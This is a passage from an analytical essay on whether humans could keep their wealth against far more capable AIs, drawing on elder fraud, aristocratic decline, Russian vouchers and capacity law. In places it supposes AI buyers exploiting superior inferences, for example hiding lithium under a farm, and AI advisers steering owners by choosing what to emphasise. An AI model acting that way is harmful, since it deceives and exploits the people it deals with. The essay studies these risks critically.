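Calculating a leak rate requires older Americans' total wealth as well as their losses. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026) reports that baby boomers, aged 62 to 80, hold about 51% of American wealth. If households own roughly $170 trillion, that is about $87 trillion. People over 80 own more, so $90 trillion is a cautious round figure for everyone over 60. A larger total would make the rates below even smaller.

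| Measure of fraud in 2025 | Loss | Share of $90 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the FTC | $3.0 billion | 0.003% |
| Reported to the FBI | $7.7 billion | 0.009% |
| FTC's low estimate | $13.3 billion | 0.015% |
| FTC's high estimate | $119.5 billion | 0.13% |

Even at the highest rate, 0.13% of wealth a year, an owner would end up only about 6% poorer after fifty years than one who lost nothing. Older people as a group evidently lose little of their wealth to fraudsters, although many of them would be easy to outwit.

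Some people lose much more than the average. For most households, losing $310,000 would mean losing most of what they own. The leak rate may also be rising. Reported losses grew by about 38% a year between 2020 and 2025, and cheaper AI-written messages could keep them growing. If the high estimate grew at the same 38% a year and older people's total wealth stayed the same, the leak rate would pass 1% in a little over six years.

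Fraud also seems to be the smaller part of the problem. In Mazzonna and Peracchi's sample, about 19% of observations were of people with unnoticed severe memory loss. If each such loss really cost $31,000 over two years, the total would be about 1.5% of the sample's wealth, or nearly 0.8% a year. That is about six times the rate of fraud losses in the FTC's high estimate. It would also use up the whole margin of a retiree who earns 5% a year on their wealth and spends 4% of it.

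The 0.8% is a rough estimate, because the $31,000 has a margin of error of about 40% in either direction and the estimate assumes that the memory loss caused the whole difference. Some of the money may have been lost to bad luck in badly diversified portfolios rather than to smarter counterparties or disloyal agents. But bad luck should roughly cancel out across thousands of people, so persistent underperformance points to high charges, poorly judged trades or fraud.

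Neither rate is complete. People whose memory has not declined also pay hidden charges, and theft by relatives appears in the survey, if at all, only as part of an unexplained fall in wealth.

### How far the comparison carries

Most older people are not in serious decline, so an average over all of them includes many owners who can look after themselves. If AIs became much more capable than people, nearly every human owner would be outmatched. A closer comparison may be the people with unnoticed memory loss in Mazzonna and Peracchi's study, who lost about 4% of average wealth a year for two years. If losses continued at that rate for fifty years, an owner earning 5% would end up with 1.4 times their starting wealth instead of 11.5 times.

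Older people's losses usually end by the time they die, when the money passes to heirs who may be able to manage it. In an economy run by AIs, human heirs would be as outmatched as their parents, so the losses could continue from one generation to the next.

An older person can also get help from people who are as capable as the fraudster. A daughter, a bank clerk or a prosecutor can usually understand a scam that has fooled an 85-year-old, because another human designed it. They might not understand one designed by a far more capable AI. Owners would then need other AIs to protect them, and they couldn't count on those AIs' loyalty the way an older person can usually count on a loving daughter's.

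Voters have a personal interest in protecting older people because they have older parents and expect to grow old themselves. Since 2017, American law has required the FTC to report to Congress every year on its work against elder fraud. AIs would not expect to become human. They might still support laws against cheating because they wanted protection from one another, but those laws might suit AIs that own property much better than humans who do.

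Fraud also takes human scammers a lot of work, which AI could do cheaply. The low rate at which older people lose wealth may partly reflect how much work it has taken to deceive them.

Other differences favour humans in an AI economy. Cognitive decline happens to one person at a time, often without their noticing, and families may hesitate to raise it, but humans as a group would probably know that AIs were more capable. Mazzonna and Peracchi suggest tests similar to a driving test for older people who manage their own money, with an early commitment to hand over control if they fail. Such tests are hard to design and many people would resent them, whereas a rule that protected all human owners would not need to single anyone out.

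It is less certain that knowing about their decline would be enough to protect people's wealth. People who had noticed their decline lost little on average, but there were so few of them that the true average could be anywhere from a loss of about $25,000 to a gain of about $14,000. They did not measurably move their money out of risky assets, so it isn't clear what protected them. Perhaps they traded less or asked for help.

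An owner may also accept that AIs are smarter in general and still believe a particular offer is sound. Mazzonna and Peracchi found that people who had scored higher on earlier memory tests were more likely to miss a later decline in their memory, perhaps because they had good reason to trust their judgement in the past. Successful investors and business owners might have the same trouble adjusting to AI counterparties.

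Dementia can make people forget that they have paid a bill or that they own an account. Healthy owners dealing with smarter counterparties or agents would keep the abilities they have now. They could still check a balance, hold an index fund for decades and follow a rule against sending money to anyone who calls unexpectedly.

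## Whole classes of owners who lost ground peacefully

Fraud and bad investments ruin some older people, but older people as a class keep most of their wealth. Other classes of owners have lost ground as a whole, without an army or a mob taking their property. Writers on AI most often mention Europe's landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began but had become a minor economic force within two centuries.

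### Why Beren thinks ownership slips away

Beren Millidge builds his 2024 argument that owning capital will not keep humans in charge around the example of the landed aristocracy. Before industrialisation, capital mostly meant farmland. Everyone knew roughly what a field would yield, and tenants had few other ways to make a living, so landlords could charge them nearly everything they produced beyond what they needed to live. Aristocrats also controlled politics. If owning capital were enough to stay in charge, they should have ended up owning the factories and railways too.

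Beren gives five reasons why they did not. First, capital changed form. Factories earned higher returns than farms and could grow much faster, so people who started with a single mill overtook families with great estates. In an AI economy, the valuable assets might be computing power, AI systems or things nobody can yet predict, and owners of today's assets may be slow to switch.

Beren doubts that owners can avoid such losses by buying a small part of everything. Index funds hold established companies, while most of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new ones. Even professional investors can't buy into every start-up in Silicon Valley. The best new firms may also need little outside money. Many industrialists borrowed enough for one factory or mine and then used the profits to expand, so outsiders had few chances to invest.

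The third reason is that owners don't know how much their capital is worth to each user, so they cannot charge each one the most they would pay. Landowners charged factory builders the market rent, and the builders kept the rest of the gain. Beren expects AIs that trade on their own account to build up capital in the same way, even if humans start with all the capital and act together as a monopoly. This assumes that AIs can own property, or at least control it as if they owned it.

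The fourth reason is that these gains compound, and the fifth is that managers know more than the owners they work for. The compounding can be severe. Suppose that total wealth doubles, and that existing owners keep what they have and receive a fraction f of the new wealth. If every later doubling works the same way, and existing owners divide their part in proportion to what they hold, then after n doublings the original owners have

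wealth = (1 + f)^n times what they started with

share of the total = ((1 + f)/2)^n

| Part of new wealth that goes to existing owners | Original owners' wealth after ten doublings | Their share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 974 times the start | 95% |
| 90% | 613 times | 60% |
| 50% | 58 times | 6% |
| 0% | unchanged | 0.1% |

Beren guesses that existing owners capture less than half of the value, both in the Industrial Revolution and today.

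Unlike the leak-rate formula, this one has no term for losses. The newcomers take nothing from the original owners, who become much richer in every row but the last. Dilution can make owners poorer in absolute terms only if their old assets also lose value, as a farm does when cheaper food arrives from abroad. Beren accepts that human living standards may rise throughout and points out that a minor rich family today has comforts and medicine that no medieval lord had. He also expects the change to take decades or centuries, and he expects human political power to outlast human economic power.

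David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, used the same example in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. English aristocrats had land and political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, but they largely missed out on the new wealth. As he understood it, they ended up "a little bit poorer in absolute terms", a stronger claim than Beren's, which was about their share of wealth.

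As a modern parallel, Duvenaud described an ordinary person who foresaw the AI boom but could not buy shares in Anthropic because it was private at the time. If such a company later goes public, ordinary investors can buy shares, but they will have missed its earlier growth. Still, Duvenaud thinks it plausible that humans could collect a small rent from the AI economy forever.

### What happened to the British aristocracy

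Historians have offered several explanations for the landowners' losses that don't involve anyone outwitting them. The London Review of Books' review of David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* describes a financial collapse between 1875 and 1925. Imports from the Americas pushed down the price of British grain and meat for seventy years. Income tax eventually reached 97.5% and death duties 65%, and threats to redistribute land led many great landowners to sell.

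More recent work puts the decline later. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) uses all the available probate records for Britain's hereditary peers, which show what each peer left at death. On average, peers did not become poorer during the farm depression of the late nineteenth century, even relative to other people. Their serious decline began with the Second World War. From the 1980s their wealth recovered to Victorian levels after adjusting for inflation, but not relative to other people's.

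This doesn't fit Duvenaud's account very well, because the absolute loss came about a century after the Industrial Revolution. The records begin too late to cover the revolution itself, but estimates by the economic historian Peter Lindert suggest that titled families and merchants pulled further ahead of the middle class during it.

Landowners also coped with the change in capital better than Beren's first two reasons would suggest. *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870-1935* (Rothery, 2007) examines landed families in Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire. Farm incomes and land values fell, but the families kept up their overall wealth by moving money out of land and into safer investments, which they could do without finding the best new companies.

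From the 1880s, many new peers were businessmen, and they were much richer than the landed peers. According to *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018*, these newer families then lost wealth more steeply than the old ones, until the difference disappeared. If the old landowners had declined because cleverer businesspeople outwitted them, business families should have kept their own money more successfully. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a founder's heirs may not inherit the founder's talent, but it suggests that the main pressures affected large fortunes of every kind. The richest 1% of people in Britain owned about 70% of its wealth around 1900 and less than 20% in the early 1980s.

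Taxes could have caused much of this loss. Suppose a family earns 5% a year on its wealth, spends 4% of its wealth each year, and pays 65% of everything in death duties once every thirty years. Each heir would inherit less than half of what the previous one did. This exaggerates the effect, because the top rate applied only to the largest estates and many families found ways around it. But the loss is large, and it doesn't require the owner to make a single bad bargain. It is closer to expropriation than to drain, since Parliament changed the law to take the money.

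Some of the decline may also be an illusion, because the study's figures leave out family trusts and gifts made before death. The study cites Neil Cummins, who attributes 20% to 32% of the fall in the richest Britons' wealth up to 1992 to such hidden wealth. If he is right, the aristocracy's lawyers and advisers were often protecting its wealth rather than draining it.

Probate records can't show whether a particular estate sold for too little, so outwitting may have contributed to the aristocracy's decline. But that decline is weak evidence that outwitting was a major cause, and better evidence that owners can lose their relative position for other reasons.

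### Families that stay rich

Clark and Cummins (2015), in *Intergenerational wealth mobility in England, 1858-2012*, found that wealth lasts longer in families than people usually suppose. They tracked families through 18,869 people with rare surnames who died in England and Wales over that period. Family wealth was still correlated five generations apart.

Comparisons of parents with their children suggest that family wealth fades much faster. Clark and Cummins reconcile the two results by supposing that families have an underlying position that passes down more reliably than the wealth recorded at any one death. Small differences in the share of its lead that a family keeps each generation compound over time. A family that kept 40% each generation would have about 1% of its original lead after five generations, while one that kept 70% would have about 17%.

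The persistence of family wealth is limited comfort to human owners. Rich families also pass on education, connections and perhaps ability, and an heir who loses an inheritance can earn another fortune. We can't tell from a correlation how much of the persistence comes from the property itself, which may be all that humans have left in an AI economy. The heirs were also about as intelligent as the people they dealt with.

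### Russia's vouchers

When Russia privatized its state companies, ordinary people understood very little about what they owned. In October 1992 the government began issuing vouchers for shares in these companies. Each had a face value of 10,000 rubles and cost its recipient 25 rubles, or about five cents. The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians* reports that some 144 million people received one. They could use it to buy shares in their own employer, bid for shares at public auctions or invest in a fund. They could also sell it, so the scheme divided a collective holding into pieces that individuals could part with, as the United States had once done with tribal land.

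The Moscow Times' *Poll Points to Apathy on Voucher*, published shortly before the vouchers expired in mid-1994, reports what 1,201 people had done with theirs:

| Use of the voucher | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Sold it | 30% |
| Put it in an investment fund | 28% |
| Bought shares in their own employer | 10% |
| Bought shares in another company | 8% |
| Gave it away | 12% |
| Nothing | 12% |

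Many people sold their vouchers cheaply. The Moscow Times' *The Voucher* gives a low of 3,950 rubles in March 1993 and a high of nearly 50,000 a year later. Much of that rise was inflation, but the dollar price rose too. It stayed below $10 until at least June 1993 and had passed $20 by early November, according to Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), who helped to design the programme. People who sold in the first months therefore got less than half as many dollars as they would have by waiting until November.

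Ignorance is one possible explanation for this. Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman (2018), in *From Soviets to oligarchs*, write that households found it very hard to know what to do with vouchers or how to value them. Some managers tried to keep households uninformed. The managers of the Hotel Minsk in central Moscow disguised its name before the auction, apparently so that they could buy the shares cheaply themselves. They failed, and the hotel became one of the most highly valued companies in the sale.

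But the sellers had reason to distrust the shares. At auction prices, all of Russian industry was worth only $5 billion to $10 billion. Boycko and colleagues calculated that manufacturing companies were worth about $100 per employee, compared with $100,000 in the United States. Poor productivity might explain a tenfold gap, since Russian wages were about a tenth of Western ones. A shortage of money could not easily explain the remaining hundredfold gap, because foreigners could bid and about $15 billion had left Russia in 1992. They concluded that investors expected workers, managers and the state to take about 99% of the value before outside shareholders received anything.

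The 99% is what remains after the other explanations are accounted for, so it may also include ordinary risk and confusion. But there is also direct evidence of the problem. In 78% of companies, the staff chose an option that let workers and managers buy 51% of the shares at a price that inflation had made very low. Companies sold only about a fifth of their shares at the voucher auctions. A nurse or a pensioner, who had no company to buy into on these terms, could compete only for that fifth.

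Managers then defended their control by rigging shareholder votes, refusing to record share purchases and physically threatening challengers. Knowledge was not much help against these tactics. A Russian graduate of Harvard Business School bought 6% of the Vladimir Tractor Works, where he had once worked, and tried to become its chief executive, but lost to the existing manager. Russian courts often failed to enforce property rights, so the case is an imperfect guide to a world where courts do enforce them.

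Giving a voucher to a fund was no safer. About 500 funds collected 23.2% of all vouchers, but their share of the privatised companies was only about a quarter as large, according to *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*. *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization*, in The Moscow Times, describes almost daily television reports of unlicensed funds that had collapsed after their directors disappeared with the proceeds. People who gave their vouchers to such funds did worse than those who sold them for cash.

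Poverty probably made some people sell, but there is little evidence of it. The Moscow Times reports that sellers distrusted the scheme, not that they were desperate for money. One trader it interviewed thought older people took vouchers more seriously because they were poorer. A voucher was also worth about as much as a meal at Pizza Hut, so many people may have sensibly decided that it didn't deserve much thought.

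Inflation did far more obvious damage, though mostly to other property. In 1990, household financial assets, mainly savings accounts, were worth 70% to 80% of a year's national income. Consumer prices rose nearly 5,000-fold between 1990 and 1996, making the old savings almost worthless. Even savers who understood finance well would have lost this money unless they had moved it into something else in time.

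### The flats they kept

Russians did much better with their homes. From 1992, tenants could take ownership of their flats for free. Novokmet and colleagues estimate that private housing grew from less than 50% of national income in 1990 to about 200% in 2015. Household financial assets recorded in Russia were worth only 20% to 30% of national income in the late 1990s. Even in 2008, after a decade of rapidly rising share prices, they were worth less than in 1990. By 2015, rich Russians held about as much wealth offshore as the whole population held in financial assets at home.

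The same people received both flats and vouchers, so their lack of financial experience, the inflation and the courts were the same in both cases. People living in a flat can see what they own and use it without relying on a manager to pay them. They also need somewhere to live, so they have a strong reason not to sell it for the price of a meal. Vouchers had to be used by a deadline, whereas some tenants waited until the 2000s to claim their flats. The comparison isn't exact, because rising house prices account for part of the gain, but it suggests that the kind of property people own can matter more than how well they understand finance.

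| Owners | Absolute wealth | Share of total wealth | Were they outmatched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British peers in the farm depression | Held up | Held up | Little sign of it |
| British peers since the Second World War | Fell, then recovered | Fell and did not fully recover | Probably not the main cause |
| Russian savers | Lost nearly all their savings | Fell | Not the cause |
| Russian voucher holders | Small gain, as the voucher was almost free | Most lost the chance of an equal share in industry | Often, but insider control mattered more |
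| Russian tenants | Rose | Rose | Often, but they kept their homes |

Of these classes, the voucher holders most resemble human owners outmatched by AIs, but they were dealing with other people. Aristocrats could hire the best lawyers in the country, invest in industry or marry into it. Owners in an AI economy could still hire AI advisers and buy shares in AI companies, but they could not learn to match the AIs' abilities or expect their children to do so. They might therefore lose wealth much faster than any of these classes did.

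## Legal capacity: a fixed standard or a relative one

If a man with advanced dementia sells his house, his family can often get the sale cancelled because he lacked *legal capacity*, the mental ability the law requires for a person's decision or contract to be binding. Under present law, a healthy adult who sold a farm too cheaply to a far more capable AI would almost certainly not get the same protection.

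Lawmakers could make the test for legal capacity compare the two sides' abilities. That might protect the farmer, but it could also take away humans' right to run their own affairs. The philosopher Daniel Wikler has argued that people much smarter than us could have the same grounds for restricting us as we have for restricting people with serious cognitive disabilities.

### How courts test capacity

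The main statute in England and Wales is the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Under the Act, a person lacks capacity for a particular decision if they can't make it for themselves because of an impairment of their mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it works. Someone can't make a decision if they are unable to do any one of these things:

- understand the relevant information, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice and of not choosing
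- retain that information, though a short time may be enough
- use or weigh it
- communicate the decision in some way

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) describe the Act's test of capacity as "functional" because it concerns how a person makes a decision. Neither a foolish choice nor old age proves incapacity. Capacity varies from one decision to another, so a person may have the capacity to buy groceries but not to sell a house.

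In English law, as McKendrick explains in *Incapacity*, a court will set aside a contract because one party lacked capacity only if the other party knew. This rule protects people who deal honestly with someone whose impairment they couldn't see. Under the Act, people who lack capacity must also pay for necessary goods and services, but no more than a reasonable price.

American courts often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of contract law. Under section 15, someone with a mental illness or defect can cancel a contract if they could not reasonably understand its nature and consequences. They can also cancel if they understood it but could not act reasonably, provided the other party had reason to know of their condition.

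A Massachusetts appeal court applied this test to the sale of a house on Cape Cod. Viola Farnum, who was 90, had sold it for little more than half its market value to a young man who mowed her lawn. The trial judge upheld the sale because she had signed during a lucid interval, but the appeal court disagreed. According to LexPlug's *Farnum v. Silvano*, a lucid interval may be enough to make a will, but a contract also requires the ability to understand the consequences and act reasonably.

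### When the other side is much cleverer

Neither test measures the other side's intelligence. Suppose an AI offers to buy a healthy farmer's land, and only the AI can work out what the land will be worth. The farmer may be as unable to weigh the most important information as someone with dementia, but has no impairment and so has capacity under the English Act. Coventry City Council's public guide, *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, likewise says that everyone has trouble making decisions at times, but that the Act is for people whose mind or brain works differently because of illness, disability, drugs or alcohol.

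The farmer might still pass the part of the test about understanding. Under section 3 of the Act, a person understands information if they can follow an explanation suited to their circumstances, such as one in simple language or with pictures. This rule helps people with disabilities keep control of their lives, but it could also bind more owners to deals they can't really judge, because a very capable AI could explain almost any contract simply. Anyone can understand that they will receive $500,000 and lose the farm, and the explanation need not include why the buyer wants it.

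Whether the other side knew of an owner's impairment matters more than how intelligent it is, so capable AIs might help impaired owners. An AI that had read years of a customer's messages would probably notice early signs of dementia, and the AI's owner would then struggle to convince a court that it had no reason to know of the impairment.

Capacity law does little for people in mild decline. Most of the people in Mazzonna and Peracchi's study who lost money after memory loss they hadn't noticed would probably have passed a capacity test.

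### Wikler's argument

Wikler's early work on this subject concerned people with mild intellectual disabilities. If their lower intelligence justifies letting others make some decisions for them, why can't very clever people make such decisions for everyone of average intelligence?

*Coercive paternalism and the intelligence continuum* (Cofnas, 2020) describes Wikler's 1979 answer, which is that each task requires a certain level of ability, and ability beyond that level doesn't make a person more competent to do it. A racing driver handles a car far better than an ordinary driver, but both can qualify for a licence. On this view, people of normal intelligence can do everything that modern life requires, so they are all equally competent to run their own lives. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted this argument in his defence of self-government.

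It protects people of normal intelligence only while life requires no more than they can manage. In a 2009 chapter, *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement*, Wikler imagined a future in which some people had become radically more intelligent and had built a society that the rest were not clever enough to navigate. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People who can't manage the ordinary demands of life are incompetent, and others may restrict them for their own good.
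2. How demanding life is depends on how a society arranges it.
3. Societies arrange life to suit what most of their members can manage.
4. If most people became much cleverer, they would make life more demanding, until ordinary people could no longer manage it.
5. The cleverer majority could then restrict ordinary people for their own good, as people of normal intelligence now restrict those they judge incompetent.

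If competence depends directly on how a person compares with others, ordinary people would become incompetent once enough others were much cleverer, even if life had become no harder. The review of *Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports Wikler's conclusion that neither account gives ordinary people a secure right to self-determination. Insisting on that right might even be unfair, because it would burden the more intelligent.

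Wikler was writing about enhanced humans, but much of the argument still applies if AIs take their place. A human could then keep title to a farm but lose the right to sell it, rent it out or choose who manages it.

### Where the argument could fail

People can make life more or less demanding. Wikler contrasts life on a farm with life in New York City, where intelligence is a bigger advantage. Financial life has also become harder. European structured products, for example, grew more complex.

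A complicated economy can still be simple for the people who use it. Few people could explain how satellite navigation works, yet it has made finding an address easier. AIs could likewise run an economy that no human understood and still offer humans bank accounts simpler than today's. They might not want to, since sellers can profit from their customers' confusion. If humans then became unable to manage their affairs, the cause would be choices about how to treat them, and not simply the AIs' cleverness.

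The claim that life's demands match what most people can manage is weaker. Most people make a losing offer in the oil-company puzzle, and many don't know what their own bank charges them. They fall short of what their situation requires, but no court would declare them incompetent.

Cofnas argues that differences in intelligence within the normal range affect how well people judge their own interests, and that this sometimes justifies coercing less intelligent people for their own good. Courts have not drawn that conclusion, and they intervene when someone has an impairment but mostly leave healthy people to bear the consequences of their own mistakes. If courts continued to do this, an AI economy could ruin large numbers of ordinary people without anyone declaring them incompetent. Wikler's argument would then fail as a prediction about the law, but the owners would still have lost their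 wealth.

In Wikler's future, the cleverer majority could change the law because its members are citizens who can vote. But AIs might do most of the trading in an economy without having any votes, and human legislators could keep the ordinary human as the measure of competence no matter how difficult trading became.

In a 2023 reply on behalf of classical liberalism, the philosopher Michael Gentzel accepts that liberalism allows competent people to restrict incompetent people for their own good, but denies that it allows enhanced people to restrict people of normal ability. This position requires a relevant difference between the two cases. One possible difference is that ordinary adults can form values, make plans and answer for the results, and don't lose these abilities when cleverer people are around.

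That is a good answer to anyone who thinks competence is relative, but a less complete one to the argument about rising demands, because a person could keep all their abilities and still be unable to avoid ruin in a much harder world. To defend that person's liberty, a liberal would have to argue either that freedom is worth having even when they can't avoid ruin, or that society owes people a world they can manage.

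*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that AIs could rightly restrict humans. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse for reasons accessible to them. If an AI's reasons were too complex for the people it governed, those people could not judge whether to endorse its decisions. Yet courts already restrict people with severe dementia who can't follow the court's reasons. Rawls's principle protects humans only if they still count as citizens who are owed a justification, and Wikler's argument puts that status in doubt.

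Whether protecting self-determination would unfairly burden the cleverer majority depends on how society did it. Making AIs do all their business slowly and simply enough for humans to follow would be very expensive. Offering humans a few plain contracts with standard terms and long deadlines would be much cheaper, because AIs could still deal with each other in their usual way.

### The power to sell and the right to be left alone

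In his first step, Wikler assumes that people who can't manage life's demands lose the right to decide for themselves. In *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, Bromwich and Millum (2026) divide that right into a power and a claim. Competent people have the power to change their legal and moral relations with others, for example by selling something or agreeing to an operation. They also have a claim against paternalistic interference with their decisions.

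Bromwich and Millum argue that the power to sell requires only the capacity to value things. A person has this capacity if they believe that something is worthwhile, feel emotions about it that they regard as fitting, and treat it as a reason to act. Many people with moderate dementia can still do so. The claim to be left alone requires more, because a person must be able to take responsibility for the outcome.

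An eight-year-old can buy a toy for $10.99, but a shopkeeper should not sell the same child an $8,000 gaming system, even if the child has emptied their savings account to pay for it. According to Bromwich and Millum, the sale would be wrong because it took unfair advantage of the child, even though it would not violate the child's rights.

If humans became like eight-year-olds in an AI economy, this view would let others stop them from making ruinous deals but would give little reason to take over their everyday spending. AI buyers would also have a duty not to exploit them, a duty that Wikler's argument leaves out.

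But healthy adults would probably keep both rights. Bromwich and Millum hold a person responsible for a decision only if that person can understand the relevant information "or the implications of their ignorance". A farmer who can't work out what information the AI has can still understand that it has more, and that this makes selling risky. The same understanding is enough for an owner to refuse a bet.

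This makes it reasonable to hold owners responsible, but it doesn't make them careful, as the oil puzzle showed.

### A standard that rises with the stakes

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed a more flexible standard in *Deciding for Others*, a 1990 book on medical decisions. Under it, the more harm a patient's choice is likely to cause, the more decision-making ability the patient needs, and the more certain others should be that the patient has it. A patient might therefore be competent to donate blood but not to refuse life-saving treatment.

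Bromwich and Millum object that a risky decision isn't necessarily a difficult one. They describe a woman with a mild cognitive impairment who has appendicitis. She understands that surgery will probably save her life, so that decision is easy for her despite the high stakes. She can't weigh the costs and benefits of an extra X-ray, though the stakes are much lower. Under a standard based on risk, she could count as competent to decide about the X-ray but not about the surgery. She could also count as competent to accept surgery but not to refuse it, which makes it unclear in what sense she can decide at all. DeMarco also argues against a sliding scale in *Competence and Paternalism* (2002).

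For property, treating acceptance and refusal differently is easier to defend. An owner who refuses to sell usually still has the farm and can change their mind next year, while a completed sale may be impossible to reverse. A law could therefore let owners turn down any offer but make it harder for them to accept a large one.

The sum at stake is a poor measure of how outmatched an owner is. Someone who can easily sell $1 million of a broad index fund at the public price may be far from able to judge a $500 options contract.

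A test that applied only to large deals would also miss losses that add up over many small ones. Suppose it covered deals above $50,000, and someone with $1 million made a hundred deals of $5,000 in a year. If they lost a tenth of the value each time, they would lose $50,000 without ever having to take the test, as much as a 5% return on their $1 million would earn them.

### Support instead of substitution

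Disability-rights advocates dispute that inability justifies restricting someone's legal capacity. Under Article 12 of the United Nations disability convention, adopted in 2006, people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and governments must give them access to the support they need to use it. In 2014, the committee that monitors the convention went further, saying governments should not deny anyone legal capacity because of poor decision-making skills. It also said they should replace *substitute decision-making*, where someone else decides for a person, with *supported decision-making*, where the person decides with help.

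A supporter might explain a contract, help someone compare two offers or tell a bank what that person wants. If serious efforts fail to establish what the person wants, the committee would have others follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than their supposed best interests. Several countries, including Canada and Australia, have declared that they understand the convention to permit substitute decisions in some circumstances.

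The English Act combines both approaches. Derbyshire County Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* describes the Act's aims as protecting people who lack capacity and maximising their ability to decide or take part in decisions. When someone still can't decide, another person can decide for them in their best interests. The decision-maker must consider the person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and involve them as far as practicable.

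Nobody has settled how equal legal capacity should work in contract law. Varney's *Redefining Contractual Capacity* points out that the convention doesn't mention contracts and gives no clear guidance on how legal capacity relates to mental capacity. Varney argues that a new definition of contractual capacity should serve social interests as well as the security of transactions. Full legal capacity for everyone would let everyone make contracts, but it may also make bad contracts harder to escape.

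Under the convention's approach, ordinary people in Wikler's future would keep their rights and get more help. Few people today could buy a house without a lawyer or a surveyor, and nobody thinks this makes them incompetent. An owner who relied on an AI to explain every large transaction would depend on the same kind of help, but much more heavily.

The difference in degree matters because the more an owner relies on a supporter, the more easily that supporter can steer them. The AI shopping assistants in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues led people towards sponsored books mainly by choosing what to emphasise. An AI that chooses which facts an owner hears about a sale could effectively make the decision for them. Article 12 requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence, but somebody would have to notice the influence before the safeguards could stop it.

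### Selling land to a superhuman buyer

Suppose a healthy woman sells her farm to an AI for $550,000. The AI has worked out that there is lithium under the farm, and other buyers would have paid $900,000 if they had known. She understood the contract but could not have discovered the lithium. The table compares this sale with a much smaller one.

| Approach | She sells a $50 bicycle to the AI | She sells the farm to the AI |
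|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard, as in present law | Bound | Bound |
| Standard relative to the other side | Can cancel | Can cancel |
| Standard that rises with the stakes | Bound | Possibly not bound |
| Bromwich and Millum's two rights | Bound | Bound, if she can take responsibility for the risk |
| Supported decision-making | Bound | Bound, after an offer of help |

Under the fixed standard, the farm's seller loses $350,000 unless another doctrine applies, such as undue influence or the rule against grossly unfair bargains. Under the relative standard, she can return the money and take back the farm, but then the AI can't rely on any purchase from a human, even at a fair price.

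Buyers would pay less for land that they might have to give back. Suppose a farm is equally likely to turn out to be worth $600,000 or $1 million within a year, and nobody yet knows which. If the sale is final, competing buyers will pay about $800,000. If the seller can cancel during the year, an alert seller will do so whenever the farm turns out to be worth $1 million. The buyer will keep the farm only when it is worth $600,000, so buyers won't pay more than that.

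Alert sellers still do well, because they end up half the time with $600,000 and half the time with a farm worth $1 million. But a seller who has spent the money on a new home may be unable to return it, and one who doesn't follow land prices won't know when to return it. Both give up land worth $800,000 on average for $600,000, losing a quarter of its value because of a rule meant to protect them. They are in much the same position as naive bank customers, whose charges pay for other people's discounts.

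Some buyers might refuse to deal with humans at all. Owners who wanted to keep their land could tolerate this, but it would be a serious problem for retirees who support themselves by selling assets.

A relative standard would do less damage if it covered only particular transactions. An older paper, *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people*, defended laws of this kind for people with intellectual disabilities, arguing that findings of limited competence could give them more freedom than all-or-nothing judgements while keeping the protection they needed.

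A similar law for outmatched owners might leave them free to shop, rent and invest in index funds, but make a sale of land to a much more capable buyer binding only after an independent adviser had examined it. The buyer could then rely on the contract and would not need to lower the price to cover the risk of cancellation. The seller would still need a loyal adviser who was capable of finding the lithium and would tell them about it.

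## Unfair bargains between unequal parties

The woman who sold her farm to an AI for $550,000, without knowing about the lithium, had legal capacity, so capacity law does not release her from the sale. The buyer may still have wronged her. Philosophers have argued about such cases since antiquity, and courts have several doctrines that consider both parties to a deal instead of only one.

### Grain at Rhodes and tobacco in New Orleans

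In Cicero's *De Officiis*, a book about duties written in 44 BC, a merchant brings grain to Rhodes during a famine. He knows that other grain ships are close behind, but the Rhodians don't. Cicero asks whether he may keep quiet and sell at the famine price. The Stoic philosopher Diogenes of Babylon thought he could. His pupil Antipater thought nobody should profit by hiding what the other side has an interest in knowing, and Cicero sided with Antipater.

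According to the French jurist Pothier, whose discussion appears in a long note to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), most later writers thought the merchant did not have to tell buyers that more grain was coming. They held that he owed buyers an honest account of the grain itself, and that his profit rewarded him for arriving first and risking the voyage. Pothier doubted that a merchant who takes 100 livres for grain he knows will be worth 20 in two days could believe he was giving equal value. But he thought this was a matter for the merchant's conscience and that a court should not hear the complaint.

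The American case began early on 19 February 1815, when Hector Organ learned that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty, which would end the naval blockade of New Orleans. Soon after sunrise he bought 111 large casks of tobacco from Peter Laidlaw's firm for $7,544.69. A partner in the firm asked whether there was any news that might raise the price, and Organ apparently said nothing. At eight o'clock a handbill announced the peace. The price of tobacco rose by 30% to 50%, which made Organ's purchase worth about $2,300 to $3,800 more.

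Chief Justice John Marshall held that Organ had no duty to share the news. He wrote that such a duty would be hard to limit where both sides had equal access to the information. But neither side was allowed to do anything to mislead the other, and the court ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether Organ had done so.

Organ's lawyer, Francis Scott Key, called the seller's demand "a romantic equality" and argued that people are never equally informed, "either of facts or of the inferences from such facts". An AI buyer's advantage may lie almost entirely in the inferences. If it found the lithium by combining old public geological surveys, the farm's owner could have read them too but had no real chance of reaching the same conclusion.

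### Knowledge earned, found or worked out

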